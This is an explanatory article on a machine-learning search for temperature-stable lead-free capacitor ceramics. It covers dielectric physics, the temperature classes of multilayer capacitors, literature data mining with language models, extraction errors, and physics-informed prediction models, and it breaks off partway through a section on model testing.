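# Machine-learning search for heat-stable, lead-free capacitor ceramics at Seoul National University

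## The announcement and what a capacitor ceramic has to do

In August 2026 Seoul National University announced that a team under the materials scientist Ho Won Jang had used machine learning to find two lead-free ceramics for capacitors, which store electric charge in nearly every circuit. The team published the work in *Nature Communications*, with the graduate student Kwanwoo Song as first author. According to the university's account, *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* (2026), the researchers collected 1,202 property records from 448 papers and explored about 150 million virtual compositions (recipes of elements and proportions). They narrowed these to 37 candidates and made two of them. Both stored charge well and continued to do so at high temperature.

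Other outlets covered the announcement within days. SciTechDaily's *AI Searched 150 Million Materials* (2026) republished the university's text on 31 August, and Avi Blizovsky's *Artificial Intelligence Scanned 150 Million Material Compositions* (2026) retold the story in Hebrew on 1 September. Both take their numbers from the university, so neither is independent confirmation.

### How a ceramic stores charge

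A simple capacitor is a pair of metal plates with an insulator between them. A battery connected to the plates moves electrons from one to the other until the voltage between them equals its own. No steady current crosses the insulator, but the electric field pulls its positive ions slightly towards the negative plate and its negative ions and electrons slightly towards the positive one. This leaves a thin sheet of negative charge on the insulator's surface next to the positive plate and a matching positive sheet on the opposite surface. The two sheets cancel part of the field, which lowers the voltage between the plates, so the battery can add more charge before the voltages match again.

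An insulator in this role is a dielectric. Its dielectric constant, written εr, is the factor by which it raises the stored charge above what the same plates would hold with a vacuum between them. (Engineers also call it relative permittivity.) For flat plates the capacitance C, meaning the charge stored per volt, is

C = ε₀ · εr · A / d

where A is the area of the plates, d is the distance between them, and ε₀ is a constant of nature, 8.854 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre. Take a ceramic layer with a dielectric constant of 3,422, an area of 1 mm² and a thickness of 1 µm. In metres the area is 10⁻⁶ and the thickness is also 10⁻⁶, so they cancel, and the capacitance is 8.854 × 10⁻¹² × 3,422, or about 30 nanofarads. A vacuum gap of the same size would give about 9 picofarads.

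A processor's power supply may need capacitors with a thousand times the capacitance of this 30-nanofarad layer, and a circuit board has no room for a thousand square millimetres of plate. The multilayer ceramic capacitor, or MLCC, solves this by stacking many small layers. Manufacturers print metal electrodes on thin sheets of unfired ceramic, pile up the sheets and fire the whole block at once. Alternate electrodes connect to the left and right ends of the chip, so every ceramic layer sits between a positive and a negative plate, and the capacitances add. Three hundred layers like the one above give about 9 microfarads in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of ceramic.

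Murata, one of the large manufacturers, sells multilayer ceramic capacitors (MLCCs) with capacitances from a few picofarads to several hundred microfarads, and the smallest measure 0.16 by 0.08 mm. MLCCs mainly steady the power supply to semiconductor chips and remove electrical noise that would make the chips malfunction. Nakamura, Yao and colleagues write in *Development of Dielectric Materials for Multilayer Ceramic Capacitors*, a Japanese-language review of their work on such materials, that semiconductor devices cannot be expected to operate normally without MLCCs.

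A designer who wants more capacitance from the same block of ceramic can make the layers thinner or raise the dielectric constant. In a block of fixed volume V, halving the thickness d of each layer doubles its capacitance and makes room for twice as many layers, so the total capacitance, ε₀ · εr · V / d², rises fourfold. Much of the industry's progress came from thinner layers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2005), in *A Study on the Electrical Properties of High-Capacitance MLCCs*, credited nickel electrodes, which made thinner layers possible at an acceptable cost.

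But thin layers have to withstand strong fields. Five volts across 1 µm is five million volts per metre, and halving the thickness doubles that. At some point the insulation fails, or the layer is only a few ceramic grains thick and a single flaw can short it. In the formula, a higher dielectric constant raises capacitance without this penalty, so there is always demand for a better material. *[100]-Oriented BaTiO₃ via reaction-mediated texturing with SrTiO₃ templates*, a paper by Ko, Chun and colleagues at a Korean university and Samsung, described raising the dielectric constant as a permanent challenge for the MLCC industry.

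### Barium titanate and its peak

Ko and colleagues wanted to improve barium titanate, BaTiO₃, the lead-free ceramic on which most high-capacitance MLCCs are based. It has the perovskite crystal structure, general formula ABO₃, which can be pictured as a cube with a large A ion at each corner, a small B ion at the centre and an oxygen ion in the middle of each face. The six oxygens form an octahedral cage around the B ion, and neighbouring cages share corners throughout the crystal. In barium titanate, A is barium, with a charge of 2+, and B is titanium, with a charge of 4+.

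Perovskites tolerate substitution remarkably well. Another element can take over some of the A or B sites as long as it roughly fits and the charges still balance. The charges need only balance on average, so equal parts of sodium (1+) and bismuth (3+) can stand in for barium. Chemists judge the fit with the Goldschmidt tolerance factor,

t = (rA + rO) / [√2 · (rB + rO)]

where the r's are the radii of the A, B and oxygen ions. A value of 1 means that the ions pack exactly. With standard radii barium titanate comes out at about 1.06. The barium ions are a little too big, they hold the oxygen cage open, and the titanium ion has slack around it.

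That slack accounts for much of the high dielectric constant. Above about 125°C the titanium ion sits, on average, at the centre of its cage, but below that temperature it settles around a tenth of an ångström off-centre, and neighbouring titanium ions shift the same way. Each cell of the crystal then has a positive end and a negative end even with no voltage applied. A crystal is ferroelectric if it has such a spontaneous polarization and an electric field can reverse it. The temperature at which it loses the polarization on heating is its Curie temperature.

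Near the Curie temperature the crystal is on the verge of changing from one arrangement to the other, and a small push moves the ions a long way. The simplest version of Landau's theory of phase transitions puts this in one line. Write the crystal's free energy as a function of its polarization P in a field E:

F = ½ a (T − T₀) P² + ¼ b P⁴ − E P

The fourth-power term hardly matters for a weak field above the transition, so the energy is lowest where P = E / [a (T − T₀)]. The polarization produced by a given field therefore grows without limit as the temperature T falls towards T₀. The dielectric constant rises in the same way, following the Curie–Weiss law, εr ≈ K / (T − T₀). For barium titanate, K is roughly 150,000 degrees and T₀ is about 110°C. T₀ is a little below the Curie temperature because the crystal switches abruptly before the curve can diverge. The law gives a dielectric constant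 of about 7,500 at 130°C, 3,750 at 150°C and 1,700 at 200°C.

Below the Curie temperature, the dielectric constant falls from its peak but stays in the thousands in most ceramics, partly because an electric field can still tilt the polarization more easily than it can increase its magnitude. Ko and colleagues' approach depends on this difference. Single crystals of barium titanate respond far more strongly along some directions than others, so a ceramic whose grains all line up the right way should outperform one with randomly oriented grains.

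The peak is a problem for engineers because a capacitor of plain barium titanate would hold several times more charge per volt at 125°C than at room temperature, then lose most of that gain over the next few tens of degrees. According to the university, the sharp change occurs at around 125°C. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Strain-engineered H(Ca1-xSrx)2Nb3O10 layered perovskite ceramics*, put the onset of instability in barium titanate-based capacitors at 120°C and turned to a different family of layered crystals to avoid it. Electronics near an electric vehicle's motor or inside a power converter can reach such temperatures in ordinary use.

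### What disorder does to the peak

The usual remedy is to make the crystal less uniform, for example by replacing some of the titanium with zirconium. Zirconium ions carry the same charge but are larger and have little tendency to move off-centre, so they interrupt the rows of titanium ions that would otherwise shift together. A little zirconium just lowers the Curie temperature. When zirconium fills more than roughly a quarter of the B sites, the crystal no longer has a single transition. Polar regions a few nanometres across form at different temperatures, depending on which ions are nearby, and they point in different directions. A material in this state is called a relaxor. With still more zirconium, the remaining dipoles are so isolated that they freeze in random directions on cooling, forming a dipolar glass. *A Local-Phase Framework for the BaTi₁₋ₓZrₓO₃ Phase Diagram* (2025) follows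 these changes from ferroelectricity onward as the zirconium content rises.

In a relaxor the dielectric constant still has a maximum, but a broad one. Each region contributes a peak of its own, and the measured curve is something like the sum of them all. Researchers often describe the breadth with a modified Curie–Weiss law,

1/εr − 1/εm = (T − Tm)^γ / K′

where εm is the highest value of the constant, Tm the temperature at which it occurs and K′ a fitted number. An exponent γ of 1 means an ordinary sharp ferroelectric peak. A value near 2 means a fully developed relaxor, whose curve is rounded at the top.

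Broadening the peak usually lowers it, because different regions reach their maximum at different temperatures and so never all contribute fully at once. The Curie–Weiss law, εr = K / (T − T₀), also implies a more basic conflict between a high dielectric constant and a stable one. The fractional change in εr per degree of warming is −1 / (T − T₀) = −εr / K, so it grows in proportion to εr. With barium titanate's K, a material with an εr of 3,750 loses about 2.5% per degree and is down by 15% after only 7 degrees. A material with an εr of 100 and the same K would need to warm by more than 250 degrees to lose as much. This happens because a lattice that a field distorts easily is close to an instability, and a change in temperature moves it towards or away from that instability.

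Commercial capacitors show the same pattern. An older catalogue from Samsung Electro-Mechanics divides MLCCs into Class I, for temperature compensation, and Class II, for a high dielectric constant. The most stable Class I type, C0G, drifts by at most 30 parts per million per degree, or 0.3% between 25°C and 125°C. Class II parts may drift by 15%, and in the least stable type in the catalogue, Y5V, the capacitance may fall by as much as 82%. The ceramics in C0G parts typically have dielectric constants in the tens, compared with thousands for Class II.

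Another machine-learning search, from autumn 2026, focused on the temperature-stable end of this range. Osama (2026), in *Machine Learning Guides New High-Permittivity Ceramic for Smaller, Temperature-Stable Capacitors*, reported on a barium neodymium bismuth titanate containing a little germanium, with very low losses and properties that barely change with temperature. The researchers made prototype chip capacitors from it. Tungsten bronzes, the family it belongs to, usually have dielectric constants of around a hundred, which is high for such a stable material but far too low to replace barium titanate in a chip that has to provide many microfarads.

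The trade-off is only a strong tendency, because the Curie–Weiss argument applies to a uniform crystal above its transition, and relaxors are not uniform. Each substitution changes several things at once, including the size of the local dipoles, how easily they turn and the range of temperatures over which they form. No formula gives the mixture with the best balance, which leaves room for a search. Jang's team compared its materials with earlier lead-free dielectrics on the size and stability of the dielectric constant. The materials were a tin-free reference ceramic called SNBT and two versions with 1 and 2 mol% tin, called SNBTS1 and SNBTS2.

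### Loss and the temperature classes

A useful dielectric also has to return the energy put into it. Under an alternating voltage, the ions move back and forth slightly behind the field, and some of the stored energy turns to heat in every cycle. Data sheets list this dielectric loss as tan δ, where δ is the angle by which the current falls short of the quarter-cycle lead it would have in a perfect capacitor. The energy lost per cycle is 2π · tan δ times the peak stored energy, so a tan δ of 0.02 means that about an eighth of that energy becomes heat.

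The heating in watts is 2π · f · C · V² · tan δ, where f is the frequency and V is the root-mean-square alternating voltage. The 9-microfarad stack described earlier, with a tan δ of 0.02 and 0.3 volts of ripple at 100 kHz, would produce about 10 milliwatts. That is a fair amount for a grain of ceramic, and the heat in turn shifts the dielectric constant. Relaxors need particular care because their polar regions turn more sluggishly as they cool, so the loss tends to rise on the cold side of the peak. At the hot end, charge leaking through the ceramic adds further loss. A flat curve for the dielectric constant is therefore a poor guide to the loss, and researchers have to measure both.

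The industry judges the constant by a three-character code from the Electronic Industries Alliance, a former US trade body. The first letter gives the lowest temperature, the digit gives the highest, and the last letter gives the permitted change in capacitance over that range. Catalogues from Taiyo Yuden and Samsung Electro-Mechanics list most of the common codes, and Taiyo Yuden's uses 25°C as the reference temperature. X6R is less common, but its meaning can be worked out from the characters it shares with other codes.

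| Code | Lowest temperature | Highest temperature | Permitted change from the 25°C value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X5R | −55°C | 85°C | ±15% |
| X6R | −55°C | 105°C | ±15% |
| X7R | −55°C | 125°C | ±15% |
| X6S | −55°C | 105°C | ±22% |
| X7S | −55°C | 125°C | ±22% |
| Y5V | −30°C | 85°C | +22% to −82% |

A 10-microfarad X7R capacitor has to stay between 8.5 and 11.5 microfarads from −55°C to 125°C. With plain barium titanate, the capacitance moves far outside that range at the hot end. Manufacturers still make X7R parts from it by adding small amounts of other elements, which collect in the outer shell of each grain and leave the core almost pure. The core and shell reach their peak permittivity at different temperatures, so together they give a flatter curve, as in a relaxor but on a coarser scale.

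The classes cover only temperature. Capacitance also declines slowly with age, for instance. Samsung Electro-Mechanics treats that separately and notes that the heat of soldering restores the capacitance a part has lost in storage.

Strictly, a class applies to a finished capacitor. But a sample's capacitance is proportional to its dielectric constant if its area and thickness stay fixed, and thermal expansion changes them too little to matter against a 15% limit. Researchers can therefore measure the dielectric constant of a plain ceramic disc from −55°C upwards and tell which class's limits the material would meet before anyone builds a multilayer chip from it.

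## Building a data set from published papers

A model that predicts how the dielectric constant changes with temperature must be trained on measured curves, which the standard materials databases do not supply. Most of their entries come from quantum-mechanical calculations on perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero. Such a calculation gives no usable dielectric constant for the cubic form of barium titanate, which is stable above about 125°C, because the cubic crystal is unstable without thermal motion. Mixed ceramics are even harder to calculate, because several elements share the same sites at random and the calculation has to cover a large block of crystal instead of one small cell.

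Laboratories have measured thousands of these ceramics, but each group published only a handful. Luo, Hao and Liu (2024), in *Deep learning based on small sample dataset*, had few samples and widely scattered data for predicting the properties of doped strontium titanate, a close relative of barium titanate. The data are also hard to collect from a typical paper, because the composition is in the text, the firing temperature is in the methods section, a few headline values are in a table, and the full temperature curve appears only in a graph. Battery researchers have the same problem. According to *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a 2026 review of ion-conducting solids, many of the most informative data are in plots rather than the prose.

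Jang's team therefore used multimodal literature mining, in which software extracts data from text, tables and graphs together, and obtained the 1,202 records from 448 papers. Blizovsky adds that language models did the extraction. The university's account does not include the models' names, an accuracy figure or a description of the separate steps. Teams on similar projects have published more detail, so their work has to serve as the guide to each step.

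### From paper to record

Extraction starts with a search for relevant papers, and a careless search returns many irrelevant ones. In keyword tests for *Graph-FINDER*, a 2026 system for rebuilding data from published figures, abbreviations such as "PCM" (phase-change material) sometimes returned irrelevant papers. A search for "high dielectric constant" similarly finds work on polymer films and on the insulating layers in transistors. Access also limits which papers can be used. Baig, Khattak and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations*, used the research index OpenAlex to find open-access publications, which avoids subscription barriers but leaves out many older papers. The university's account does not include the Seoul team's search terms, the years the search covered or the number of papers rejected.

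The software then has to find each sample's composition and firing conditions. Older pipelines do this with regular expressions, search patterns such as "a number followed by °C". These are fast and predictable, but they miss any wording the programmer did not foresee. Language models can handle new wording, but they sometimes supply a plausible value that the paper does not contain. Baig and colleagues combined the two methods to extract data on the inks used to make perovskite solar cells and LEDs. They first ran regular expressions on each paper, then used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to recover formulas, concentrations and additives that the regular expressions had missed.

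Dopants, elements added in small amounts, cause particular trouble. *Graph-FINDER* reports that authors described hosts and dopants so inconsistently that its developers listed the recurring phrasings by hand and wrote rules for interpreting them. In "barium titanate doped with 1% tin", the tin may replace 1% of the titanium, or the researchers may have mixed tin oxide into finished barium titanate, which leaves more B-site ions than A-site ions. If the 1% is tin oxide by weight, it comes to about 1.5 mol%. The discrepancy of about 0.5 mol% is half the difference in tin content between the Seoul team's two tin-containing ceramics.

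Firing conditions matter partly because they set the grain size. Barium titanate with grains about 1 µm across can have a room-temperature dielectric constant near 5,000, compared with 2,000 or less for coarse grains of the same composition. Papers usually list at least two heat treatments: calcination, which forms the compound from raw powders, and then sintering, which fuses the pressed disc at a higher temperature. A program that extracts only the first temperature listed will record the calcination temperature instead of the sintering temperature.

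The temperature curve is just a line of pixels, and software has to turn it back into numbers. It first locates two labelled ticks on each axis. If the temperatures T₁ and T₂ are at horizontal positions x₁ and x₂, a point at position x has the temperature

T = T₁ + (x − x₁) · (T₂ − T₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

The vertical axis works the same way unless it is logarithmic. The midpoint between 100 and 10,000 is 1,000 on a logarithmic axis and 5,050 on a linear one, so confusing the two gives badly wrong values. The software then follows one colour or marker shape across the plot and takes a reading every few degrees.

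With a clear figure this is quite accurate. If 300 degrees span 600 pixels and dielectric constants from 0 to 6,000 span 400 pixels, a two-pixel error is 1°C horizontally or 30 units vertically, which is less than 1% for a material with a dielectric constant around 3,500. The method is less accurate for dielectric loss. Many figures, including the Seoul team's, show the loss curves along the bottom of the same plot, usually with a second scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 0.5 over the same 400 pixels, a two-pixel error is 0.0025, which is 12.5% of a loss of 0.02.

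Some newer projects use vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In *Prompt Engineering Accelerates the Data‐Driven Discovery of Photocatalysts* (2026), researchers used them to look for 19 parameters in the prose, tables and figures of 175 articles from the previous decade on a light-driven catalyst for making hydrogen. These models can interpret a curve together with its legend and caption, which simple pixel tracing cannot do.

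The software needs the legend and caption to match each curve to the right composition, because a label such as SNBTS1 doesn't identify the composition by itself. The caption gives the tin content, but the software also needs the full formula of the tin-free ceramic from elsewhere in the paper and the firing temperature from the methods section. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models* describes systems that store each number with its source, so anyone who doubts a value can check the original figure.

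The same recipe can also appear in different forms in different papers. One might have (1−x)BaTiO₃–xBi(Mg₀.₅Ti₀.₅)O₃ with x = 0.1, and another Ba₀.₉Bi₀.₁Ti₀.₉₅Mg₀.₀₅O₃. The software multiplies out the first formula to get the second, so that it groups both papers' measurements under one material. It also converts temperatures from kelvins to degrees Celsius and losses from percentages to fractions.

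Once the formulas are in a standard form, simple arithmetic catches some errors. In a perovskite, the amounts on the A sites should add up to 1, and so should those on the B sites. The positive charges should add up to 6, to balance the three oxygen ions. For the example above, 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 2 = 6. A misread subscript will usually break one of these sums. Some researchers make unbalanced compositions on purpose, so flagging such a record for a human reader is safer than deleting it.

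Finally, people read a sample of the papers and compare their results with the software's. *Rational Design of Single-Phase High-Entropy Oxides via Large Language Model Data Mining* (2026) used the language model gpt-oss-120B and regular expressions to collect data on oxides that combine many metals in one crystal. A manual check found that this method was 96% accurate at extracting the data and linking them to the right material, and 100% accurate at calculating the proportions of the metals. But the data came from abstracts, which contain no curves to trace.

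Errors also accumulate over the steps. If the composition, label and curve were each right 96% of the time, independently, only about 88% of records would be right in all three, and a set of 1,202 would contain roughly 140 records with a mistake. The real number for the Seoul set could be much lower or higher.

### The Seoul records and larger collections

The university calls the 1,202 entries "dielectric-property records" and does not list their fields. A model that predicts the dielectric constant at each temperature needs training data that connect at least a composition, a temperature and a measured constant. The data set averages 2.7 records per paper, and a single digitized curve can easily have fifty points, so the team evidently did not count every point on every curve as a record. The university does not say whether a record is a whole curve or a few selected values, or whether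 it includes the measuring frequency or the firing conditions.

A much larger set of measured curves already existed. Murata, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven analysis and visualization of dielectric properties curated from scientific literature*, collected experimental data from over 20,000 samples using Starrydata, a web system that helps people extract data from figures and tables by hand. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS) worked on the project with the company Murata, which shares its name with one of the researchers. NIMS's summary, *Visualizing and Analyzing Dielectric Properties from Literature Figures Using Starrydata* (2025), describes the result as about 20,000 temperature-dependent data sets on perovskite-type oxides. Electronics For You's *World's Largest Dielectric Materials Database* gives the number of source papers as more than 5,000, which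 is about four samples per paper.

So at least one database has the kind of data that the standard collections lack, and it is nearly 17 times the size of the Seoul set. At ten minutes per curve, 20,000 curves would take more than 3,300 hours of human labour, or nearly two years of one person's working time. Murata and colleagues trained models on the data and repeatedly discarded the least useful inputs to find which features of a composition mattered most. Because the models were hard to interpret, the team also grouped similar materials to look for trends.

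It is unclear from the university's account why Jang's team built its own data set, or whether it used any of the Starrydata curves. If some papers appear in both sets, comparing the data extracted by people with the data extracted by software would give a direct estimate of the extraction error.

Software that reads only the text can process papers faster because it doesn't have to trace graphs. But a sentence usually gives one number, such as the dielectric constant at room temperature or the temperature at which it peaks. A model could learn the height and position of the peak from such sentences, but little about the slopes on either side, and a capacitor's temperature class depends on those slopes.

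Anyone who builds an automatic pipeline also has to choose between precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted records that are correct, and recall is the share of available records that the software extracts. Suppose the literature contains 2,000 usable records. A lenient pipeline might extract 1,600 records, with 320 wrong, and a strict one might extract 1,000, with 30 wrong. The lenient one still produces more correct records, 1,280 against 970, and for a common material the errors may average out. In a small data set, though, an unusual composition may appear only once, so a wrong value can't be checked against a second measurement.

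This favours strictness for a set the size of the Seoul team's, but strict rules tend to bias the set against papers with complicated formulas and crowded graphs. Those papers are more useful in a search for new mixed ceramics than another clean measurement of barium titanate.

### Errors that survive the extraction

Swapping two curves does more harm than misreading one slightly. Suppose a figure shows curves for barium titanate containing 5% and 15% zirconium, and the software confuses their colours. Each record contains real measurements and looks fine individually, but a model trained on both would learn that zirconium raises the Curie temperature, when it actually lowers it. A reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the curves with the text, which usually states the peak temperatures, or by checking that the peak moves steadily in one direction as the zirconium content rises. The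 undoped sample is also a useful reference, because a curve labelled as pure barium titanate that peaks at 60°C is probably mislabelled.

Differences in measuring frequency are harder to spot, because each measurement is correct. In a relaxor the polar regions need time to turn, so a faster alternating voltage moves the peak to a higher temperature. Researchers usually describe the shift with the Vogel–Fulcher law,

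f = f₀ · exp[−E / k(Tm − Tf)]

where f is the measuring frequency, Tm is the temperature of the peak, k is Boltzmann's constant, and f₀, E and Tf are fitted numbers. Tf is the temperature at which the regions would freeze completely. With plausible values of 10¹² Hz for f₀ and 0.05 electronvolts for E, the peak is 28 degrees above Tf at 1 kHz and 42 degrees above it at 1 MHz. If one paper used 1 kHz and another 1 MHz, and the data set does not include the frequency, a model will attribute this 14-degree shift to some difference in composition. Many papers plot several frequencies for the same sample, so the software has to select the same one each time or keep them all with their labels.

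The composition can be wrong even when the software copies it correctly. Most papers give the nominal composition, which is the proportions of the powders as weighed out. Bismuth and sodium partly evaporate during firing, and many laboratories add a little extra to compensate, in amounts that vary. In sodium bismuth titanate, a bismuth shortage of about 2% can turn a good insulator into a conductor of oxygen ions, which raises the loss at high temperatures. Two papers may therefore have the same formula but very different curves. A wide disagreement is a warning sign, but only chemical analysis of the fired ceramic can identify the cause, and many papers do not include it.

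Unwanted compounds that form alongside the intended crystal add to the problem, because they use up some of its elements and the main crystal no longer matches the formula. Cruse, Baibakova and colleagues (2023), in *Text Mining the Literature to Inform Experiments and Rationalize Impurity Phase Formation*, used the literature on bismuth ferrite, BiFeO₃, to investigate how such impurities arise. This kind of work depends on authors reporting impure samples as well as pure ones.

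Researchers rarely publish results for ceramics that crack in the furnace, leak too much current to measure, or have unremarkable dielectric constants. Leaving these out can greatly raise the average. Suppose that the dielectric constants in a family of compositions follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 800, and that researchers publish only those above 2,000. The published mean would be nearly 2,500, and a model trained on these papers would overestimate the dielectric constant of a typical member of the family by about two-thirds.

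Researchers usually test a model by hiding some of the records during training and then having the model predict them. This test does not reveal this bias, because the hidden records went through the same selection. Some poor results are published, mainly in papers that test a series of compositions and continue past the best one. Laboratory notebooks contain many more, but few groups release them. To measure the bias in a particular model, a laboratory would have to make some ceramics that the model predicts will be mediocre, as well as those it predicts will be best.

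## Training a model to predict the dielectric constant at each temperature

A machine-learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers so that the formula's outputs come close to the measurements in a data set. *AI-driven literature mining speeds discovery of heat-stable lead-free dielectric materials* calls the Seoul team's model physics-informed and shows two of the curves it predicted. The account does not name the algorithm, list the inputs, explain how the team chose the test data or give the errors on those data. All of these details affect how far anyone can trust the predictions. For comparison, this section uses a 2026 model of another lead-free perovskite, which was trained on a data set of almost the same size and has much better public documentation.

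### From a formula to a row of numbers

A researcher must turn a recipe such as "barium titanate with 2% tin" into numbers before a model can use it. The most direct way is to give every element its own column and enter its share of the sites: 1 for barium, 0.98 for titanium, 0.02 for tin and 0 for everything else. This preserves the recipe exactly, but tin's column is no more closely related to zirconium's than to sodium's, so the model can learn about tin only from ceramics that contain it.

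Researchers therefore usually compute descriptors, which are numbers derived from the composition that reflect how its ions behave. One is the mean ionic radius on the B site. In the standard tables a titanium ion surrounded by six oxygens has a radius of 0.605 ångströms (Å), and a tin ion has 0.690 Å. If tin takes 2% of the titanium sites, the mean is

0.98 × 0.605 + 0.02 × 0.690 = 0.6067 Å

The Goldschmidt tolerance factor, which measures how well the ions fit together, uses the same average. With ionic radii of 1.61 Å for barium and 1.40 Å for oxygen, it falls from 1.0615 in pure barium titanate to 1.0606 with 2% tin.

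That change is tiny, but ceramicists work at this precision. *High capacitive energy-storage in BNT-based Pb-free relaxors* (2026) describes a relaxor with a tolerance factor of 1.0096. The fourth decimal is useful only for comparing recipes calculated from the same table of radii, because a 0.01 Å change in the B-site radius shifts the tolerance factor by about 0.005.

Averages also discard information. Zirconium has a radius of 0.72 Å, so 1.5% zirconium gives the same mean radius and tolerance factor as 2% tin. A model with only these two descriptors would predict identical curves for both ceramics. Adding the standard deviation of the radii separates them slightly (0.012 Å with tin, 0.014 Å with zirconium) and gives the model a measure of disorder, which matters for relaxors. Electronegativity, which is how strongly an atom attracts electrons, separates them further.

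The idea is much older than machine learning. In the 1970s physicists sorted two-element compounds into crystal structures by plotting two numbers calculated from the radii of the atoms' electron orbitals. Lookman, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Materials Informatics*, report that these manual classifications were more than 85% accurate.

A good descriptor lets a model apply what it has learned about one material to another. For example, engineers mix mineral particles into epoxy resin for high-voltage insulation. *Cross-material physics-informed machine learning framework for optimizing nanofiller loading in epoxy nanocomposites* replaced the name of the mineral with its permittivity so that the model could extend to minerals outside the training set.

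With only a thousand or so records, though, too many descriptors let a model fit chance patterns in the data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning with Prediction Uncertainty Quantification for d33*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) used 1,113 samples from 244 papers to predict the piezoelectric coefficient d33, the charge produced per unit of force, for ceramics based on the perovskite potassium sodium niobate. They started with 65 descriptors. Most were properties of the ions, calculated separately for the A and B sites, and they added the tolerance factor and the sintering temperature. Where several descriptors rose and fell together, they kept the one that correlated best with d33, which left 11.

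A descriptor can help a model without having any physical influence on the property. Yuan and colleagues found that the magnetic moment of the B-site nuclei was an important descriptor, though it has practically no effect on how ions bond or move. It differs sharply between niobium and the elements that replace it, so it probably works as a label for the element. The team also used a program that combined the inputs into roughly 10,000 candidate formulas and picked the one that best tracked d33. That formula subtracts a unit-cell length from the nuclear magnetic moment, which makes sense only if the numbers were rescaled beforehand. It is safer to treat the formula as a compact summary of the data than to read it, as Yuan and colleagues do, as evidence about electronic structure and lattice distortion.

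### Adding temperature

d33 is normally a single room-temperature value, whereas a capacitor designer needs a curve. There are several ways to make a model produce one. The simplest is to add the measuring temperature as another input, so that a curve with fifty points becomes fifty rows with the same descriptors and different temperatures. Another is to have the model predict a few numbers that define the curve, such as the height, position and breadth of the peak, and to draw the curve from a formula like the modified Curie–Weiss law. That needs less data, but it cannot reproduce a curve with two peaks. He, Wang and colleagues, in *Machine learning assisted prediction of dielectric temperature spectrum of ferroelectrics*, addressed this very problem and noted that predicting a spectrum accurately can be difficult.

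*From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) takes the first approach for electro-optic crystals, whose refractive index changes with voltage. Temperature, strain and bias field are inputs, so researchers can use the same model to propose a new composition or to find the temperature at which an existing crystal works best. The published data are the weak point, because only about a fifth of the electro-optic records include both temperature and strain.

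The Seoul model's predicted curves cover a broad range of temperatures, but either method could have produced them. Using firing temperature as an input raises a separate problem, because nobody knows the best value for a ceramic that hasn't been made. It was among the most useful inputs for the niobates, but a model that relies on it needs a guess for every virtual composition.

Predicting a curve also changes which errors matter. Suppose a ceramic's dielectric constant really falls by 8% between 25°C and 125°C, comfortably within the 15% limit of the X7R class. If the model is 5% too high at both temperatures, the predicted fall is still 8%. If it is 5% too high at 25°C and 5% too low at 125°C, the predicted fall is

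1 − 0.92 × 0.95 / 1.05 = 0.168

or about 17%, and a search would reject a good material. The average error is 5% in both cases. A team looking for stable dielectrics should therefore test the predicted change with temperature as well as the individual values.

### Where the physics comes in

"Physics-informed" can mean different things. In the epoxy work, it refers to the inputs and the data. The researchers used the Maxwell–Garnett model, a standard formula for mixtures, to calculate permittivities at particle concentrations between the ones they had, but they put no physical constraint inside the machine-learning model. Yuan and colleagues use the term in much the same way, for descriptors based on the perovskite structure. This is the mildest form of physics-informed learning, since a model with excellent descriptors can still predict a physically impossible curve.

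Researchers can go further and build a physical formula into the model's structure. Takigawa, Kiyohara and Kumagai did this for the part of the dielectric response that comes from moving ions, in work announced in Tohoku University's *New Physics-Based AI Model Opens Frontiers in Dielectric Materials Exploration* (2026). Their method predicts two things separately from a crystal structure. One is the Born effective charges, which describe how much polarization results when an ion moves. The other is the properties of the crystal's vibrations. A known formula then combines them. In its simplest form each vibration contributes in proportion to

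Z² / ω²

where Z is the effective charge that the vibration moves and ω is its frequency. Halving the frequency quadruples the contribution, and the model does not have to discover this from data. But the method starts from a definite crystal structure, and a ceramic with several elements scattered over the same sites has no single small cell to start from.

Formulas can also magnify errors. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Refractory Alloy Design* (2026) describes a model that predicts two elastic constants of heat-resistant metals and uses them to calculate Young's modulus (stiffness under pulling) and Poisson's ratio (how much a stretched bar narrows). The four values are therefore always consistent. Young's modulus is accurate to within about 10%, but Poisson's ratio has a larger relative error because it depends on the ratio of the two predicted constants.

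A third place for physics is the loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. An ordinary loss is the average squared difference between prediction and measurement. A physics-informed loss adds a penalty:

loss = average of (predicted − measured)² + λ · penalty

The Curie–Weiss law says that 1/εr rises linearly with temperature above the transition in a uniform ferroelectric, so the penalty could measure how far the predicted curve departs from a straight line. The weight λ sets how strictly the penalty enforces the law. The penalty needs no measured values, so researchers can apply it even to compositions that nobody has made. But relaxors, the materials most likely to be stable, follow a rounded curve, so a heavy penalty based on the ordinary Curie–Weiss law would distort the predictions for them.

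Researchers can instead leave the model unchanged and apply the physics afterwards, for example by discarding any recipe whose charges do not balance. Such a filter removes impossible candidates but does not improve the predictions for the rest.

The alloy model had no physics penalty or filter, yet all its predictions met the Born criteria, the conditions a crystal must satisfy to resist small deformations. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Refractory Alloy Design* attributes this to the training set, which contained only mechanically stable alloys, and warns that this advantage becomes a limitation once experimental data are introduced. Similarly, a model trained on successfully fired perovskites will predict a plausible dielectric constant for a recipe that would separate into two compounds in the furnace.

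The university's account mentions only "physical knowledge", which could mean any of these methods. *Embedding science in AI for inverse materials design* (Lyu, Xiong and Zhang, 2026) suggests that embedding scientific knowledge may be especially useful when a model has to extrapolate. That is plausible for penalties and built-in formulas, which still apply outside the range of the measurements. Descriptors help there only if the new material resembles the old ones in the properties the descriptors capture.

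### Testing on a small data set

Researchers usually withhold two groups of records from a model's training. They use the validation set to choose settings such as the model's size, and keep the test set for a single final check. If they use the test set to choose the settings, the final error comes out too low.

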